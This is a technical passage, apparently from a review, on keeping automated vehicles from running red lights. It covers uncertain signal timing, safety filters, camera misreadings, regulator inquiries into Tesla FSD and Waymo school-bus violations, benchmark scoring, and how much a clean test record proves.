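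Xiao and colleagues offer a pass-or-fail test for those cases. A recorded drive fails if their method can find a controller that would have violated the ranked rules less. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because it shows only that the search found nothing better under its vehicle model and scoring. The result also depends on where the test starts. The car in the example passes if the test begins 24 m from the line, because by then it has to break one of the two rules, but fails if the test begins at 40 m, where it could still have stopped comfortably. An auditor should therefore start the test before the last point where the car could have stopped, so that a controller doesn't pass because of a conflict it created.

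## Allowing for uncertain signal timing

A car can satisfy every constraint in its program and still run a red light if the program has the wrong switching time. The arrival windows and signal barriers described so far treat switching times as known. This works for a fixed-time signal with an accurate clock, but traffic-responsive signals change their timing from one cycle to the next.

Some vehicles can change the timing too. A late bus can get *priority*, which makes the signal hold a green or return to it sooner. A fire engine or a train can trigger *preemption*, which interrupts the normal sequence. SAE International's *Minimum Requirements to Support Traffic Signal Priority and Preemption* (2025) specifies how connected vehicles request either by radio. Clocks can also drift, and messages can arrive late.

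Signal timing can vary by tens of seconds. *Signalized Corridor* (Mathew, Li and Bullock, 2019) analysed six traffic-responsive signals along one road in West Lafayette, Indiana. In the morning peak, the end of green varied by up to 10 seconds at River Road and by at least 20 seconds at Airport Road, where students often trigger a long pedestrian phase. Around midday, the green at Airport Road could start up to 60 seconds early.

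### What a timing message promises

SAE International's *Connected Intersections Implementation Guide* (2026), still a draft, requires US intersections to broadcast an earliest end, a latest end and an estimate of the next green. The underlying message standard makes the likely end and its confidence code optional.

| Field | Meaning | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest end | Soonest time the phase can end | A bound, barring preemption or failure |
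| Latest end | Last time the phase can end | A bound with the same exceptions, and sometimes "unknown" |
| Likely end | Most probable time of the change | An estimate between the two bounds |
| Confidence | Probability attached to the likely end | Depends on how the operator calculates it |
| Next green | When this movement next gets a green | An estimate |

Once the signal controller has decided when to end the green, the earliest and latest possible end times are the same. In the draft's example of a pedestrian crossing, the green for cars can at first end anywhere in a 57-second range. When a pedestrian presses the button, the range shrinks to a single time, and the next green starts 30 seconds later. After that, only preemption or a failure can change when the green ends.

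The earliest end can also change. In another example from the draft, a green cannot end before 22 seconds. A detected car extends this to 25 seconds, and an approaching connected car extends it to 28. Because no traffic is waiting on the cross street, the light then stays green until a car arrives there at 38 seconds. From 28 to 38 seconds, the earliest end is always the present moment.

The confidence code has 16 levels, from 21% to 100%, but none between 98% and 100%, so it cannot represent a risk of 1 in 1,000. Mathew and colleagues also found no guidelines for how operators should fill in many of the optional fields.

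Software can also misread missing values. In a sample message from Mobilidata, a Flemish traffic-data programme, the likely end of the phase is 2 seconds away and the latest end is 54 seconds away, but the field for the earliest end contains the code 36001. That code used to mean "unknown", but newer versions of the standard use 36111. Software that recognizes only the newer code would treat 36001 as a time and put the earliest end of the phase 50 minutes away.

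### Planning for the worst switching time

Suppose the green can end at any time e between e_min and e_max, and the car crosses the line at time τ. To pass in this green whatever happens, the car needs τ ≤ e for every possible e. The smallest e is the hardest to meet, so the condition becomes

τ ≤ e_min.

If the car waits, the next green can start at any time s between s_min and s_max, and the same reasoning gives

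τ ≥ s_max.

A buffer for clock and position errors tightens both limits. The second limit must be based on the latest time the red could end. The draft guide sets the start time of the next phase to the *earliest* end of the current one, so a planner that used this field would have the wrong bound. If the latest end is unknown, the car must remain able to stop until it observes the green.

A car is 100 m from the stop line, travelling at 12 m/s. The speed limit is 14 m/s, and the car can accelerate at up to 2 m/s². The green will end 6 to 14 seconds from now, most likely after 10. For now, yellow is treated the same as red. The car would reach the line in 8.3 seconds at its current speed, or in 7.2 seconds if it accelerated to the limit as quickly as possible. The green could end before either time, so under the robust rule the car plans to cross on the next green. If yellow and red together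 last 30 seconds, that green will start 36 to 44 seconds from now, so the car plans to arrive after 44 seconds.

A planner that used only the likely end of the green would keep going, because the car would reach the line in 8.3 seconds and the green would likely end at 10. If all end times from 6 to 14 seconds are equally probable, the green would end before the car reached the line in 29% of cases. The robust rule avoids this, but in the other 71% it makes the car miss a green it could have caught.

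Further ahead, a robust plan may not exist at all. A car can rely on a green only between its latest possible start and its earliest possible end, and if the timing varies enough, the latest start comes after the earliest end. In one of Mathew and colleagues' sample profiles, the light was green no more than about 92% of the time at any point in the cycle. Sun, Guanetti and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Eco-Driving Control of Autonomous Vehicles Connected to Traffic Lights*, point out that allowing for every possible delay, however unlikely, can force a car to wait a whole cycle.

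### Accepting a stated risk

Sun and colleagues therefore use a *chance constraint*, which caps the probability of missing the window. They add a random delay α to the normal start of green s, to represent signal variation or a queue, and require

P(τ ≥ s + α) ≥ 1 − η,

where η is the accepted risk, typically 0.01 or 0.001. If F(x) is the probability that the delay is at most x, this is the same as

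τ ≥ s + F⁻¹(1 − η).

The car arrives late enough to allow for all but the longest delays. The corresponding condition for the end of a green light is P(e < τ) ≤ η.

How much this helps depends on the distribution. If the green in the example is equally likely to end at any time from 6 to 14 seconds, accepting a 1% risk moves the deadline only from 6 to 6.08 seconds. If instead 99.5% of greens end between 10 and 14 seconds and 0.5% between 6 and 10, evenly spread within each range, a 1% limit allows the car to cross as late as 10 seconds. It can then hold its speed, at an actual risk of about 0.3%. A 0.1% limit sets the deadline at 6.8 seconds, and the car has to wait.

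The 0.5% has to be estimated. *Optimization of Vehicle Trajectories Considering Uncertainty in Actuated Traffic Signal Timings* (2022) criticizes an earlier chance-constrained controller for using general probability distributions instead of real signal data. Even an estimate from real data may be wrong. If 5 greens in 1,000 recorded cycles ended early, the true share could plausibly be just over 1%.

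A *distributionally robust* chance constraint allows for this. It requires the risk to stay below η for every probability distribution in a set 𝒟 that is consistent with the data:

P(τ ≥ s + α) ≥ 1 − η for every P in 𝒟.

In the example, a cautious set would include the case where just over 1% of greens end early, all of them before 8.3 seconds. The worst-case risk would then exceed 1%, so the car would have to wait. Sun and colleagues derive their version from samples of signal timing. In simulation, their method used 40% less fuel than a modified model of a human driver, with a similar arrival time. That comparison shows the benefit of planning with signal information, but not how much fuel or time the extra robustness adds.

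The protection covers only the distributions in the set. If the samples contain no preemption and the set does not otherwise account for it, the calculated risk excludes it.

### A small risk at every light for a year

A risk of 1 in 1,000 sounds small for one light. But a car that passes 20 lights a day on 300 days a year makes 6,000 approaches. If it takes the full permitted risk η at each of them, and the outcomes are independent, the probability of at least one violation in n approaches is

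1 − (1 − η)ⁿ.

| Risk per light | Average violations per year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 60 | Almost certain |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6 | 99.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6 | 45% |
| 1 in 600,000 | 0.01 | 1% |

Most approaches involve no risk, because the light is already red or the green is certain to last. If the car takes the full permitted risk at only one light in ten, a limit of 1 in 1,000 still gives 0.6 violations a year, or one every 20 months.

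Very small limits are also hard to justify from data. A signal with an 80-second cycle completes about 390,000 cycles in a year. If no green ended too early in that time, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate would still be about 1 in 130,000, so a year of records from one signal cannot support a limit of 1 in 600,000. Chance constraints help decide which green to aim for, but they are a poor substitute for a rule that keeps the car able to stop.

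### Keeping a stop available

A car can plan for the likely end of the green without relying on that prediction if a filter enforces the earlier rule for acting before the yellow. Under that rule, the car must always be able either to stop or to reach the line before the red, even if the yellow begins immediately. The car can then follow the energy-saving plan until the light changes and still have a lawful option when it does.

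If the car in the example brakes at 3 m/s² after a response delay of 0.5 seconds, and the yellow lasts 3 seconds, then at 12 m/s the car needs 30 m to stop and covers 36 m during the yellow. Wherever it is when the yellow begins, it can stop before the line or cross it before the red, so it can hold its speed as it approaches. If the yellow begins after 6 seconds, the car is 28 m from the line and crosses 2.3 seconds later, before the red. If preemption brings the yellow forward to 4 seconds, outside the promised range, the car is 52 m away and stops.

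The yellow light makes this possible because it gives a few seconds' notice of the red. It also relaxes the robust rule by moving the deadline from 6 to 9 seconds, so the car at 100 m can now commit to passing. A car at 130 m could not commit, because it would need at least 9.4 seconds even if it accelerated to the speed limit. But because it can still stop, it can approach at 12 m/s, then stop if the yellow begins after 6 seconds or cross if it begins after 8.

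This works only where the law allows entry on yellow and the yellow is long enough for the car's speed. If the car must clear a 20 m intersection before the red, at 12 m/s it can pass only from within 11 m. Between 11 and 30 m, it can neither clear the intersection in time nor stop, as in a dilemma zone, so it has to slow down or get earlier notice from the message.

*Optimal Driving Under Traffic Signal Uncertainty* (Gaspard and Vladimirsky, 2022) combines this rule with a probability model. Its controller minimizes a combination of expected fuel use, discomfort and travel time when the length of the green light is random. As the light stays green, the controller rules out the end times that have passed. Suppose the green ends after 6, 10 or 14 seconds with probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%. If the light is still green after 6 seconds, the probability that it will end at 10 seconds rises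 to 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%.

The probabilities affect how the car drives, but the signal constraint does not use them. A poor estimate therefore wastes fuel or time without causing a violation. This depends on Gaspard and Vladimirsky's assumption that the car can either stop or enter the intersection in time, whatever its position and speed when the yellow begins. They also assume an empty road and a yellow light of known length.

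During a red, they require the car to stay outside the "parabola of last resort", their term for the curve of minimum stopping distances. The car must be able to stop even if the green is due within a second, so a late green cannot cause a violation. The delay is modest if the car plans for it. At 12 m/s, with the 30 m stopping distance from the example, the car can aim to be 30 m from the line when the green appears and cross 2.5 seconds later without braking.

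### When the message itself is wrong

The rule still requires the car to know the current phase. The draft guide allows the broadcast to lag the signal change by up to 175 milliseconds and the broadcast times to be off by up to 100 milliseconds. At 12 m/s, the car travels 2.1 m in 175 milliseconds. A slightly larger response delay in the stopping formula can cover that distance.

Real equipment does not always meet these limits. Utah DOT's *Enabling Trust and Deployment Through Verified Connected Intersections* (2025) describes tests on a road near Park City, for which the state's transport department compared radio messages with the electrical signals that control the lamps. Utah DOT has published the data for eight intersections. Problems included:

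- gaps of up to 18.4 seconds with no broadcast, although the roadside radio unit was receiving the data;
- a delay of about 6 seconds inside a radio unit;
- a yellow in the broadcast during preemption that the lamps never showed;
- far too late end times during preemption;
- 114 yellows at one site, all with an end time that failed the 100-millisecond test.

These figures show how badly messages can fail but not how often a car would encounter each fault. Some of the 114 failures may have been errors of only a few tenths of a second. Still, the department could not fully validate the corridor, though it considered the intersections very close to passing. It attributed the remaining faults partly to controllers and radio units that need manufacturer updates. Some signal controllers also had clock problems that the project team could not fix.

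A car that relied on the broadcast alone could not handle the long delays. If a yellow lasts 3 seconds and the message announcing it arrives 6 seconds late, the light has already been red for 3 seconds. A car at 12 m/s travels 221 m during an 18.4-second gap, which is more than the 200 m range that Zhu and colleagues assume.

The draft guide requires a warning when the radio unit has received no timing data for more than 300 milliseconds. That warning would not have caught the Utah gap, because the data reached the unit and only the broadcast failed, so the car has to time the gaps between messages itself. It can also reject a yellow duration longer than the one stored for that intersection. If the broadcast stops or conflicts with the camera, the car should remain able to stop until it can confirm the phase, although a camera can misread the colour too.

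There is less evidence on timing errors for learned controllers. Yang and colleagues' policy with barriers had no violations when the expected start of red was 2 seconds too late, but a fixed error of that size is much milder than a missing message or a preempted green. Zhu and colleagues leave timing errors to future work and expect their learning method could handle them without a new formulation. Training on random errors would probably make their policy more cautious, but with penalties alone it could still learn to risk running a red when the expected gain was large enough. A safer design gives the policy the likely end of the current phase, so it can save energy, and bases the filter on the observed phase, the length of the yellow and the distance the car needs to stop.

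## Learned driving from camera images and its record at red lights

Many traffic lights don't broadcast their phase, so a car usually has to read it from a camera image. This weakens what a safety filter can guarantee, because the filter will let the car cross on red if the camera software reports green.

An *end-to-end policy* is a single trained system that turns sensor data into a driving path or control command. It may react to a red light without any part of the software reporting that the light is red, in which case a filter has nothing to check unless the designer adds a separate output or detector.

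### Reading the lamp in time

At 18 m/s, the car in the earlier examples needs 63 m to stop. If the software waits for half a second of consistent images before it accepts a colour, it must start reading the lamp 72 m away. At that distance, a lamp 30 cm across is about 7 pixels wide, assuming an image 1,920 pixels wide with a 60° field of view. Low sun can wash the lamp out, a truck can hide it, and an LED lamp that pulses can look dark in a single image.

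Combining several images reduces random errors. If the software misreads one image in 1,000 and the errors are independent, the probability of misreading five in a row is 1 in 10¹⁵. But glare can last for the whole approach, so the errors are not independent and the true probability may be much closer to 1 in 1,000.

Misreading red as green is more dangerous than the reverse, because it can send the car into cross traffic. Misreading green as red delays the car and may surprise the driver behind. A designer can therefore require stronger evidence for green than for red, and treat an unreadable lamp as cautiously as a missing signal. The car will then brake unnecessarily at green lights that the camera reads badly.

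### Wrong colour, wrong lamp, ignored red

Three different faults can put a camera-based car into an intersection on red, and they look the same from the pavement.

| Fault | Example | What the car's logs would show | Effect of a filter using the car's own reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong colour | Glare makes a red lamp look green | The reported colour differs from the video | None |
| Wrong lamp | The car goes straight on a green meant for the left-turn lane | The right colour, but for another lane's signal | None |
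| Ignored red | The software reports red, but the planned path crosses the line | A correct reading and an unlawful plan | Blocks the crossing |

A filter therefore corrects only the failure in which the controller ignores a red light. To protect against the other two failures, the filter needs its own source of information, such as a second detector trained on different data, a map showing which lanes each light controls, or the signal timing message where there is one.

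A second detector helps less if it tends to fail at the same time as the first. Suppose that each wrongly reports green at 1 red light in 10,000. If the failures are independent, both detectors will be wrong at 1 red light in 100 million. If a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, such as low sun behind the signal, both will be wrong at about 1 in 100,000. Two cameras of the same type behind the same windscreen probably share many causes of failure. Lidar measures distance, so it can help to locate the lamp but not to identify its colour.

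An end-to-end system can show a red light on the driver's screen and still drive through it, possibly because the display and the driving path come from different outputs of the network. If so, a correctly displayed red light shows that the information was available, but not that it influenced the path.

### How imitation teaches the wrong cue

A policy trained by imitation can use any information that helps it predict the recorded driver's actions. Around the time a light turns green, cars in the next lane pull away, cross traffic stops, and the car ahead releases its brakes. All of these predict when the driver will start moving, and a moving car fills far more of the image than the traffic light does.

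Suppose a set of recordings contains 1,000 occasions on which a driver is waiting at a red light and the car in the next lane pulls away. In 980 of them, the waiting driver's light has also turned green. In the other 20, only the next lane has a green arrow, and the driver stays put. A policy that starts whenever the car in the next lane starts would be right 98% of the time and would run a red light in the other 20 cases.

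Training does little to correct this. If each wait lasts 30 seconds and the policy acts every 0.1 seconds, the 1,000 waits contain 300,000 steps, and the policy makes the decisive mistake in 20 of them, or 0.007%. Those mistakes would barely change the average error over all steps. Researchers call this kind of mistake *causal confusion*, in which the policy responds to something that accompanies the cause of the driver's action instead of the cause itself.

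The same statistics can produce the opposite fault, in which the car stays stopped after the light turns green. A policy that predicts "stay stopped" whenever its speed is zero is right in 299 of the 300 steps of each wait.

A developer can test for the misleading cue by editing recorded images so that only the traffic light changes colour. If the planned path stays the same, the policy is not using the light. Giving the 20 awkward cases 50 times their normal weight in training would make them count as much as 1,000 ordinary ones. Reinforcement learning in a simulator can also help, because the policy is then trained on the results of its own actions, but only if the simulator includes cases where following a neighbouring vehicle means running a red light and the reward penalizes doing so.

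### The Tesla investigation

The largest public inquiry into red lights and driver assistance concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). The US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened it on 7 October 2025. NHTSA's opening document, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. Tesla classifies FSD as partial automation, so the human driver must supervise it at all times and remains responsible for obeying the law.

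NHTSA had 18 complaints and one media report alleging that a car failed to stop fully at a red light, failed to stay stopped until the light changed, or failed to detect and display the correct signal. It also had six reports of crashes in which a car with FSD engaged entered an intersection on a red light and collided with other vehicles. Four of these crashes caused injuries.

In at least some of the crash reports, the car appeared to have stopped completely before entering the intersection. These cases are the most informative for a designer because neither a dilemma zone nor late braking can explain why a stopped car entered. The car may have started because a neighbouring car moved, or it may have responded to another lane's green light. The document does not establish which.

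Several incidents occurred at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which NHTSA took as a sign that the problem may be repeatable. This repetition suggests a cause specific to the site, such as the position of the lamps or an error in the map, more than random noise in the images. NHTSA says Tesla has since acted to address the problem at that intersection, but the document does not describe what Tesla did. A correction for one site could leave the same fault at intersections with similar layouts.

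Carrier Management (2025) quotes a complaint from Houston about a car that drove through red lights and also stopped at green ones. This suggests that the car misread the signals, since a policy that only ignored red lights would not stop at green ones. The evidence is one owner's description, without logs.

#### The December letter and Tesla's replies

On 3 December 2025 NHTSA sent Tesla a detailed list of questions. *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) cites 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports, a total of 80, up from 58 in October. These reports "may relate" to the alleged defect, and they cover driving into opposing lanes and turning from the wrong lane as well as running red lights. News reports sometimes wrongly describe them as 80 red-light violations.

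NHTSA's questions are well suited to separating the three faults. For every crash, it asks for a timeline that begins 30 seconds before the first violation and shows how the system classified each signal, whether that was accurate, whether it conflicted with map data, and what the system planned to do. A wrong classification would indicate a perception fault. If the system correctly classified a light as red but still planned to cross, that would indicate an ignored signal. NHTSA also asks for the miles driven with FSD engaged and for Tesla's own assessment of the cause.

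Tesla did not immediately comment when the investigation opened, but it released an FSD update that week, Carrier Management reported. According to CJME, Tesla has repeatedly told drivers that the system cannot drive the car by itself and that they must be ready to intervene. Those statements concern who is responsible for a violation and do not explain why the car entered on red. Drivers also need time to intervene, and some complainants said they received no warning.

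The answers were due on 19 January 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 February for all but the first question, which concerns the number of vehicles. Tesla explained that a keyword search had left 8,313 records for staff to review by hand, at about 300 a day. Tesla said the search had returned many unrelated items, so 8,313 is not a count of violations. For the detailed questions about individual incidents, it expected to process only 10 a week.

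In a second memo of the same title, dated 4 March, NHTSA gave Tesla until 13 April to describe its tests and software changes. Later that month, CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* still listed the red-light investigation as active. The headline refers to a separate investigation into whether FSD detects when glare, dust or fog impairs its cameras, which follows nine crashes and covers about 3.2 million vehicles. That investigation is relevant to red lights because conditions that hide a hazard from a camera may also hide a traffic light, but its findings cannot be counted as findings about traffic signals.

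#### Why the reports give no violation rate

Suppose, for illustration, that FSD passes a billion traffic lights a year. The 19 allegations would mean about one violation per 53 million lights if owners reported every violation, but about one per 5,300 lights if they reported only one violation in 10,000. The opening document doesn't indicate which rate is closer to the truth.

Crash reports are more systematic because US rules require manufacturers to file them. But the rules do not require companies to report miles driven or violations that don't result in a crash, as two senators noted in a letter to the regulator (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). If a car runs a red light at an empty intersection, the violation does not appear in this data.

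Supervising drivers also keep some of the software's attempts to run red lights out of the record. If attentive drivers brake in time in 19 of 20 cases, each violation on the road represents 20 attempts by the software. A low count could then reflect good drivers as easily as a good driving policy. The record shows that cars with FSD engaged have entered intersections on red and crashed, but it is not enough to calculate a failure rate or compare FSD with human drivers. Identifying the internal cause would require the logs.

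### A dimmed signal in Dallas

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver to intervene, so their behavior on the road more closely reflects their software. In May 2026, a dashcam recorded one entering Irving Boulevard in Dallas on red and driving through moving traffic. FOX 4's *Waymo robotaxi runs red light at busy Dallas intersection* reports that nobody was hurt. The person who filmed it said the car kept edging forward as if to turn, then drove into the intersection.

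Waymo told FOX 4 that the light was "heavily dimmed" when seen from the right-turn lane, and that the company was working on the problem. If so, this was a perception fault. The explanation is plausible, since some signals have shields or special lenses designed to hide them from neighbouring lanes. But Waymo is its only source, and it explains only why the car might not have recognized the red light, not why it went.

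A car that cannot read a signal still needs a default action. The car in the video may have classified the signal as dark and treated the intersection as an all-way stop, or it may have relied on another lamp. Its edging forward is consistent with uncertainty about the signal, though a video from outside the car cannot confirm this. A rule for unreadable signals would be a more useful fix than a better detector for this lamp, which would not help with other dim lamps.

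### Judging a software fix: Waymo and school buses

Waymo's record with school buses shows a fault and its repair more clearly. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and stay stopped until it finishes loading, so the rule is similar to the one for a red traffic light.

Waymo describes the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus set off again before the bus had switched off its lights or retracted its stop arm. A software feature keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. An August 2025 release changed how the system predicted other road users' behavior. After that, a waiting car sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the road.

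This case belongs with the ignored red lights, because the car responded correctly to the bus but then put avoiding an obstruction ahead of waiting. The repair changed the priorities so that avoiding an obstruction no longer comes before staying stopped. The two features had worked together without this problem until an update to a different part of the software, which is a good reason to retest compliance with every traffic rule after every release.

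Waymo installed the update on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions. In December it announced a formal recall, said the fixes were sufficient, and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

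*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the violations continued, with the Austin school district counting 23 by late January, up from at least 19 at the time of the recall. Four more in under two months, a period that included the winter holidays, is too few to tell whether the rate had fallen.

One of these later cases had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and asked a remote assistant whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to the preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The November update might not have prevented this even if it worked as intended.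 Having a human check an uncertain reading is a reasonable precaution, but it also introduces human error.

On 9 November 2026, the regulator said it had opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete. The regulator will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

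Both questions are necessary because a count of violations cannot show whether a repair failed or fixed only one of several causes. Waymo's answer is encouraging but incomplete. Citations depend on a camera recording the event and the police acting on it, and the period since March includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. A better test would compare the number of violations per stopped bus before and after the update, and sort the violations by cause. Waymo presumably has this data, since its safety chief told a local television station that its cars meet thousands of school buses a week.

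### How benchmarks score a red light

Researchers compare camera-based policies on shared benchmarks, where the true state of every light is known, so violations don't go unreported. But most papers emphasize one overall score, and the weight it gives to running a red light varies greatly.

CARLA is an open-source driving simulator with a public leaderboard. In its original formula, which many papers still use, the driving score for a route is

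score = R × 0.7^n × (factors for other infractions),

where R is the percentage of the route completed and n the number of red lights run. A collision with a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5, and one with another vehicle by 0.6. A car that finishes the route but runs one light scores 70. A car that obeys every rule and gets stuck after 60% of the route scores 60, so the benchmark ranks the lawful car lower. An average score of 90 is compatible with one red-light violation on every third route. *Bench2Drive*, a set of short CARLA routes, also reports a success rate that counts a route only if the car finishes it without an infraction, which is far more informative for this purpose.

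NAVSIM tests driving policies on camera images recorded on real roads. The policy plans the next four seconds, and a program scores the plan without letting it affect the other cars. The original score did not include traffic lights. The second version multiplies each scene's score by a term that is 0 if the plan runs a red light and 1 otherwise, so progress and comfort cannot make up for a violation. But the score ignores the violation if the human driver in the recording also ran the light. This protects against labelling errors, but it also means a policy loses no points for copying an unlawful driver.

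Averaging across scenes hides the strictness within each one. If 5% of scenes include a relevant red light, and a policy runs a tenth of those, its compliance score is still 99.5%. Published systems often score above 99% on this term, but readers can learn little from that about behaviour at red lights unless the paper gives the number of scenes that had one.

Overall scores can favour a policy that runs more red lights. In *DriveZero*, the traffic-light reward nearly halved red-light violations, but a developer who selected models by overall score would have dropped the reward. Comparisons of how policies handle red lights should therefore use violations per red light encountered, reported separately from the overall score.

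### Adding rules to end-to-end policies

One way to add rules is to use them during training. *Hydra-MDP++* (2025) trains a camera-based network to choose among a fixed list of candidate paths. The network learns to imitate human drivers and to predict, from the images, the grades that a rule-based program gives each path. This program has the true state of the lights, and one of its grades is for traffic-light compliance. On the road, the network relies on its own predictions without the program, so if it misreads a red light, it will also predict a good grade for the path that crosses on red.

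Reinforcement learning is the other common addition. *RAD* (2025) trains an end-to-end policy by trial and error in digital reconstructions of real streets, which supply realistic camera images, and reports a collision rate three times lower than that of imitation-based methods. Its rewards are based on collisions and departures from a recorded driver's path. The policy therefore learns to respond to red lights mainly by imitating human driving, and fewer collisions do not imply fewer violations. *DriveZero* rewards compliance directly, but this approach shares the weaknesses of penalty schemes described earlier.

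A designer can combine either kind of training with a run-time check, which works like the earlier safety filters but acts on the network's planned path. *REDriver* works at this stage. Only the check imposes a hard constraint, and that constraint depends on the traffic light's reported phase.

### One trained system or a separate rule layer

The main argument for a single trained system is that it loses less information. A rule layer needs a summary such as "red, this lane", which omits details such as an officer waving traffic through or crossing cars that make a reported green implausible. When glare hides the lamp, the movement of other cars is evidence about the light's phase. A trained system can weigh this evidence by its reliability, without developers having to write a rule for every combination. A separate layer can also mistake a green light for red at speed, and may then brake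 hard in front of a following car.

But the evidence that helps a network when the lamp is hidden can also make a stopped car follow its neighbour through a red, and a developer cannot easily inspect the network to find out how it weighs that evidence against the lamp. A rule layer records what phase it received and why it blocked a path, so investigators can tell a misread light from an ignored red without reconstructing the network's behaviour. It also stays the same when developers retrain the policy. In the school-bus case, a separate rule to remain stopped while the arm is out would still have applied after the prediction changed, as long as the system still recognized the arm.

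The record so far supports keeping the layer but limiting what it can do. It should be able to block a crossing but never initiate one, so that its mistakes cause delays far more often than violations. Its signal detector should share as little as possible with the policy's, because a layer that reused the policy's reading would have stopped the school-bus fault but probably not the Dallas one. To limit sudden braking, the layer should compare the two readings early in the approach, while the car can still slow gently if they disagree.

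## Testing a claim of zero violations

A controller that ran no red lights in its tests may be safe, or it may have had few chances to fail, or the simulator may have kept it from failing. If the claim rests on a proof, someone has to check that the proof's assumptions hold for the actual car and signal.

### Checking what the proof assumes

The proofs for barriers and predictive filters depend on much the same assumptions, and a tester can check each one separately.

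| Assumption | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The brakes reach the assumed deceleration within the assumed delay | Log commands and measured deceleration on wet roads, on slopes and with a full load, and use the worst stops instead of the average |
| The filter receives the true phase and switching times | Record the lamps independently and compare the two records |
| The car starts in a state from which it can obey | Test the stopping and passing conditions at the start of each run and whenever a new light takes over |
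| The filter's problem always has a solution | Log every failure on the road, and sweep a grid of states beforehand |
| The car does what the filter calculated until the next update | Recompute the motion with much shorter time steps |

Counting violations also requires the independent record of the lamps. Suppose the red starts at 40 seconds in the controller's timing but actually starts at 38. A test program that uses the controller's timing will count a crossing at 39 seconds as lawful.

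A run that starts outside the recoverable set cannot show whether the filter works, because no controller could have avoided a violation. But testers who drop such runs should report how many there were, because cars on the road will end up in these states too.

For a filter that clips one acceleration, the problem has a solution whenever the highest lower limit on that acceleration is no greater than the lowest upper limit. A tester can check this on a grid like the one for the finite-model shield, but the check can miss failures between grid points.

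Simulators can miscalculate how far a car moves between updates. SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator common in eco-driving research, calculates a new speed at each step. According to its documentation page *Change Vehicle State*, SUMO then moves the car as if it had driven the whole step at the new speed, unless the user selects a more accurate "ballistic" method. A braking car therefore stops in too short a distance. Braking from 18 m/s at 3 m/s² takes exactly 54 m, but with half-second steps the simulated car stops in 49.5 m. The error is vΔt/2, where v is the initial speed and Δt is the step length. If a controller's braking commands stop the car 2 m before the line in this simulation, the same commands would stop it 2.5 m past the line on a real road.

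### How much a clean record proves

Suppose every approach has the same probability p of a violation and the outcomes are independent. The probability of n clean approaches is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,  so p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If p were above the bound, the chance of recording no violations would have been less than 5%.

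Five clean runs are therefore consistent with a violation probability of up to 45% per run. (The approximation gives 60% because it is inaccurate for such a small n.) When 40% of the vehicles in Yang and colleagues' simulations were connected, four controlled cars passed four lights in each of five runs. A clean record over those 80 approaches is consistent with a violation probability of up to 3.7% per approach. Pooling the regular runs for all four shares of connected vehicles gives 400 approaches and lowers the bound to 0.75%.

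These bounds are too low because cars in the same group are not independent. If the first car times its arrival well, the cars behind it have an easier task. A common correction divides the number of approaches by 1 + (m − 1)c, where m is the number of approaches per run and c is the correlation between them. With 16 approaches per run and a correlation of 0.2, the 80 approaches count as 20, and the bound rises to 14%. The five runs may also have used the same trained network, in which case the result applies only to that network, not to others trained by the same method.

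Showing a violation rate below one in a million takes about 3 million approaches without a violation. At 20 seconds each, that is 1.9 years of driving, which a simulator running 100 times faster than real time could complete in a week. On the road, 500 cars would need a year, at the earlier figure of 6,000 approaches per car. A single violation raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the developer would need 4.7 million approaches in total. If the developer instead corrects the fault, they should restart the count, since the earlier approaches tested a different controller.

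Choosing the best of several controllers also makes the calculation invalid. A controller that runs one red light in 100 has a 45% chance of passing 80 approaches without a violation. If a developer trains three such controllers and reports the best, the chance that it shows no violations is 83%. The developer should therefore run the final test on new cases and decide in advance how many to use.

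The denominator, n, should include only approaches on which the car could have broken the rule. If the car reaches a green light with ten seconds of green left, counting that approach increases n without testing whether the car obeys red lights. The same statistics apply to assumptions such as the car's braking deceleration. If 100 brake tests all meet the assumed deceleration, up to 3% of stops could still fall short of it.

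### When the simulator stops the car

By default, the simulator SUMO makes cars brake hard if necessary to avoid crossing on red, even when an outside program, such as a learned policy, is controlling their speed. A record of zero red-light violations may therefore show only that the simulator's check works.

The speed mode setting controls this. It is a sum of numbers, each standing for one check: 1 for a safe following speed, 2 for the acceleration limit, 4 for the braking limit, 8 for right of way over approaching vehicles, and 16 for red lights. The default, 31, includes all five. Two other checks stay on unless their numbers are added: 32 for yielding to vehicles already inside the intersection, and 64 for the speed limit.

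| Speed mode | Effect |
|---|---|
| 31 | Default, with every check on |
| 7 | The car can run a red light if the intersection is clear |
| 39 | The car can run a red light even if the intersection is occupied |
| 96 | Every check is off |

Mode 39 is better than mode 7 for counting violations, because under mode 7 the simulator could still hold the car back for cross traffic. Mode 96 removes too much, including the limits on acceleration and braking, so a policy could avoid a violation by braking harder than any car can. By the documentation's definitions, mode 102 (2 + 4 + 32 + 64) would keep only those two limits. The simulator would then prevent neither red-light violations nor speeding, and any collisions the policy caused would also show up.

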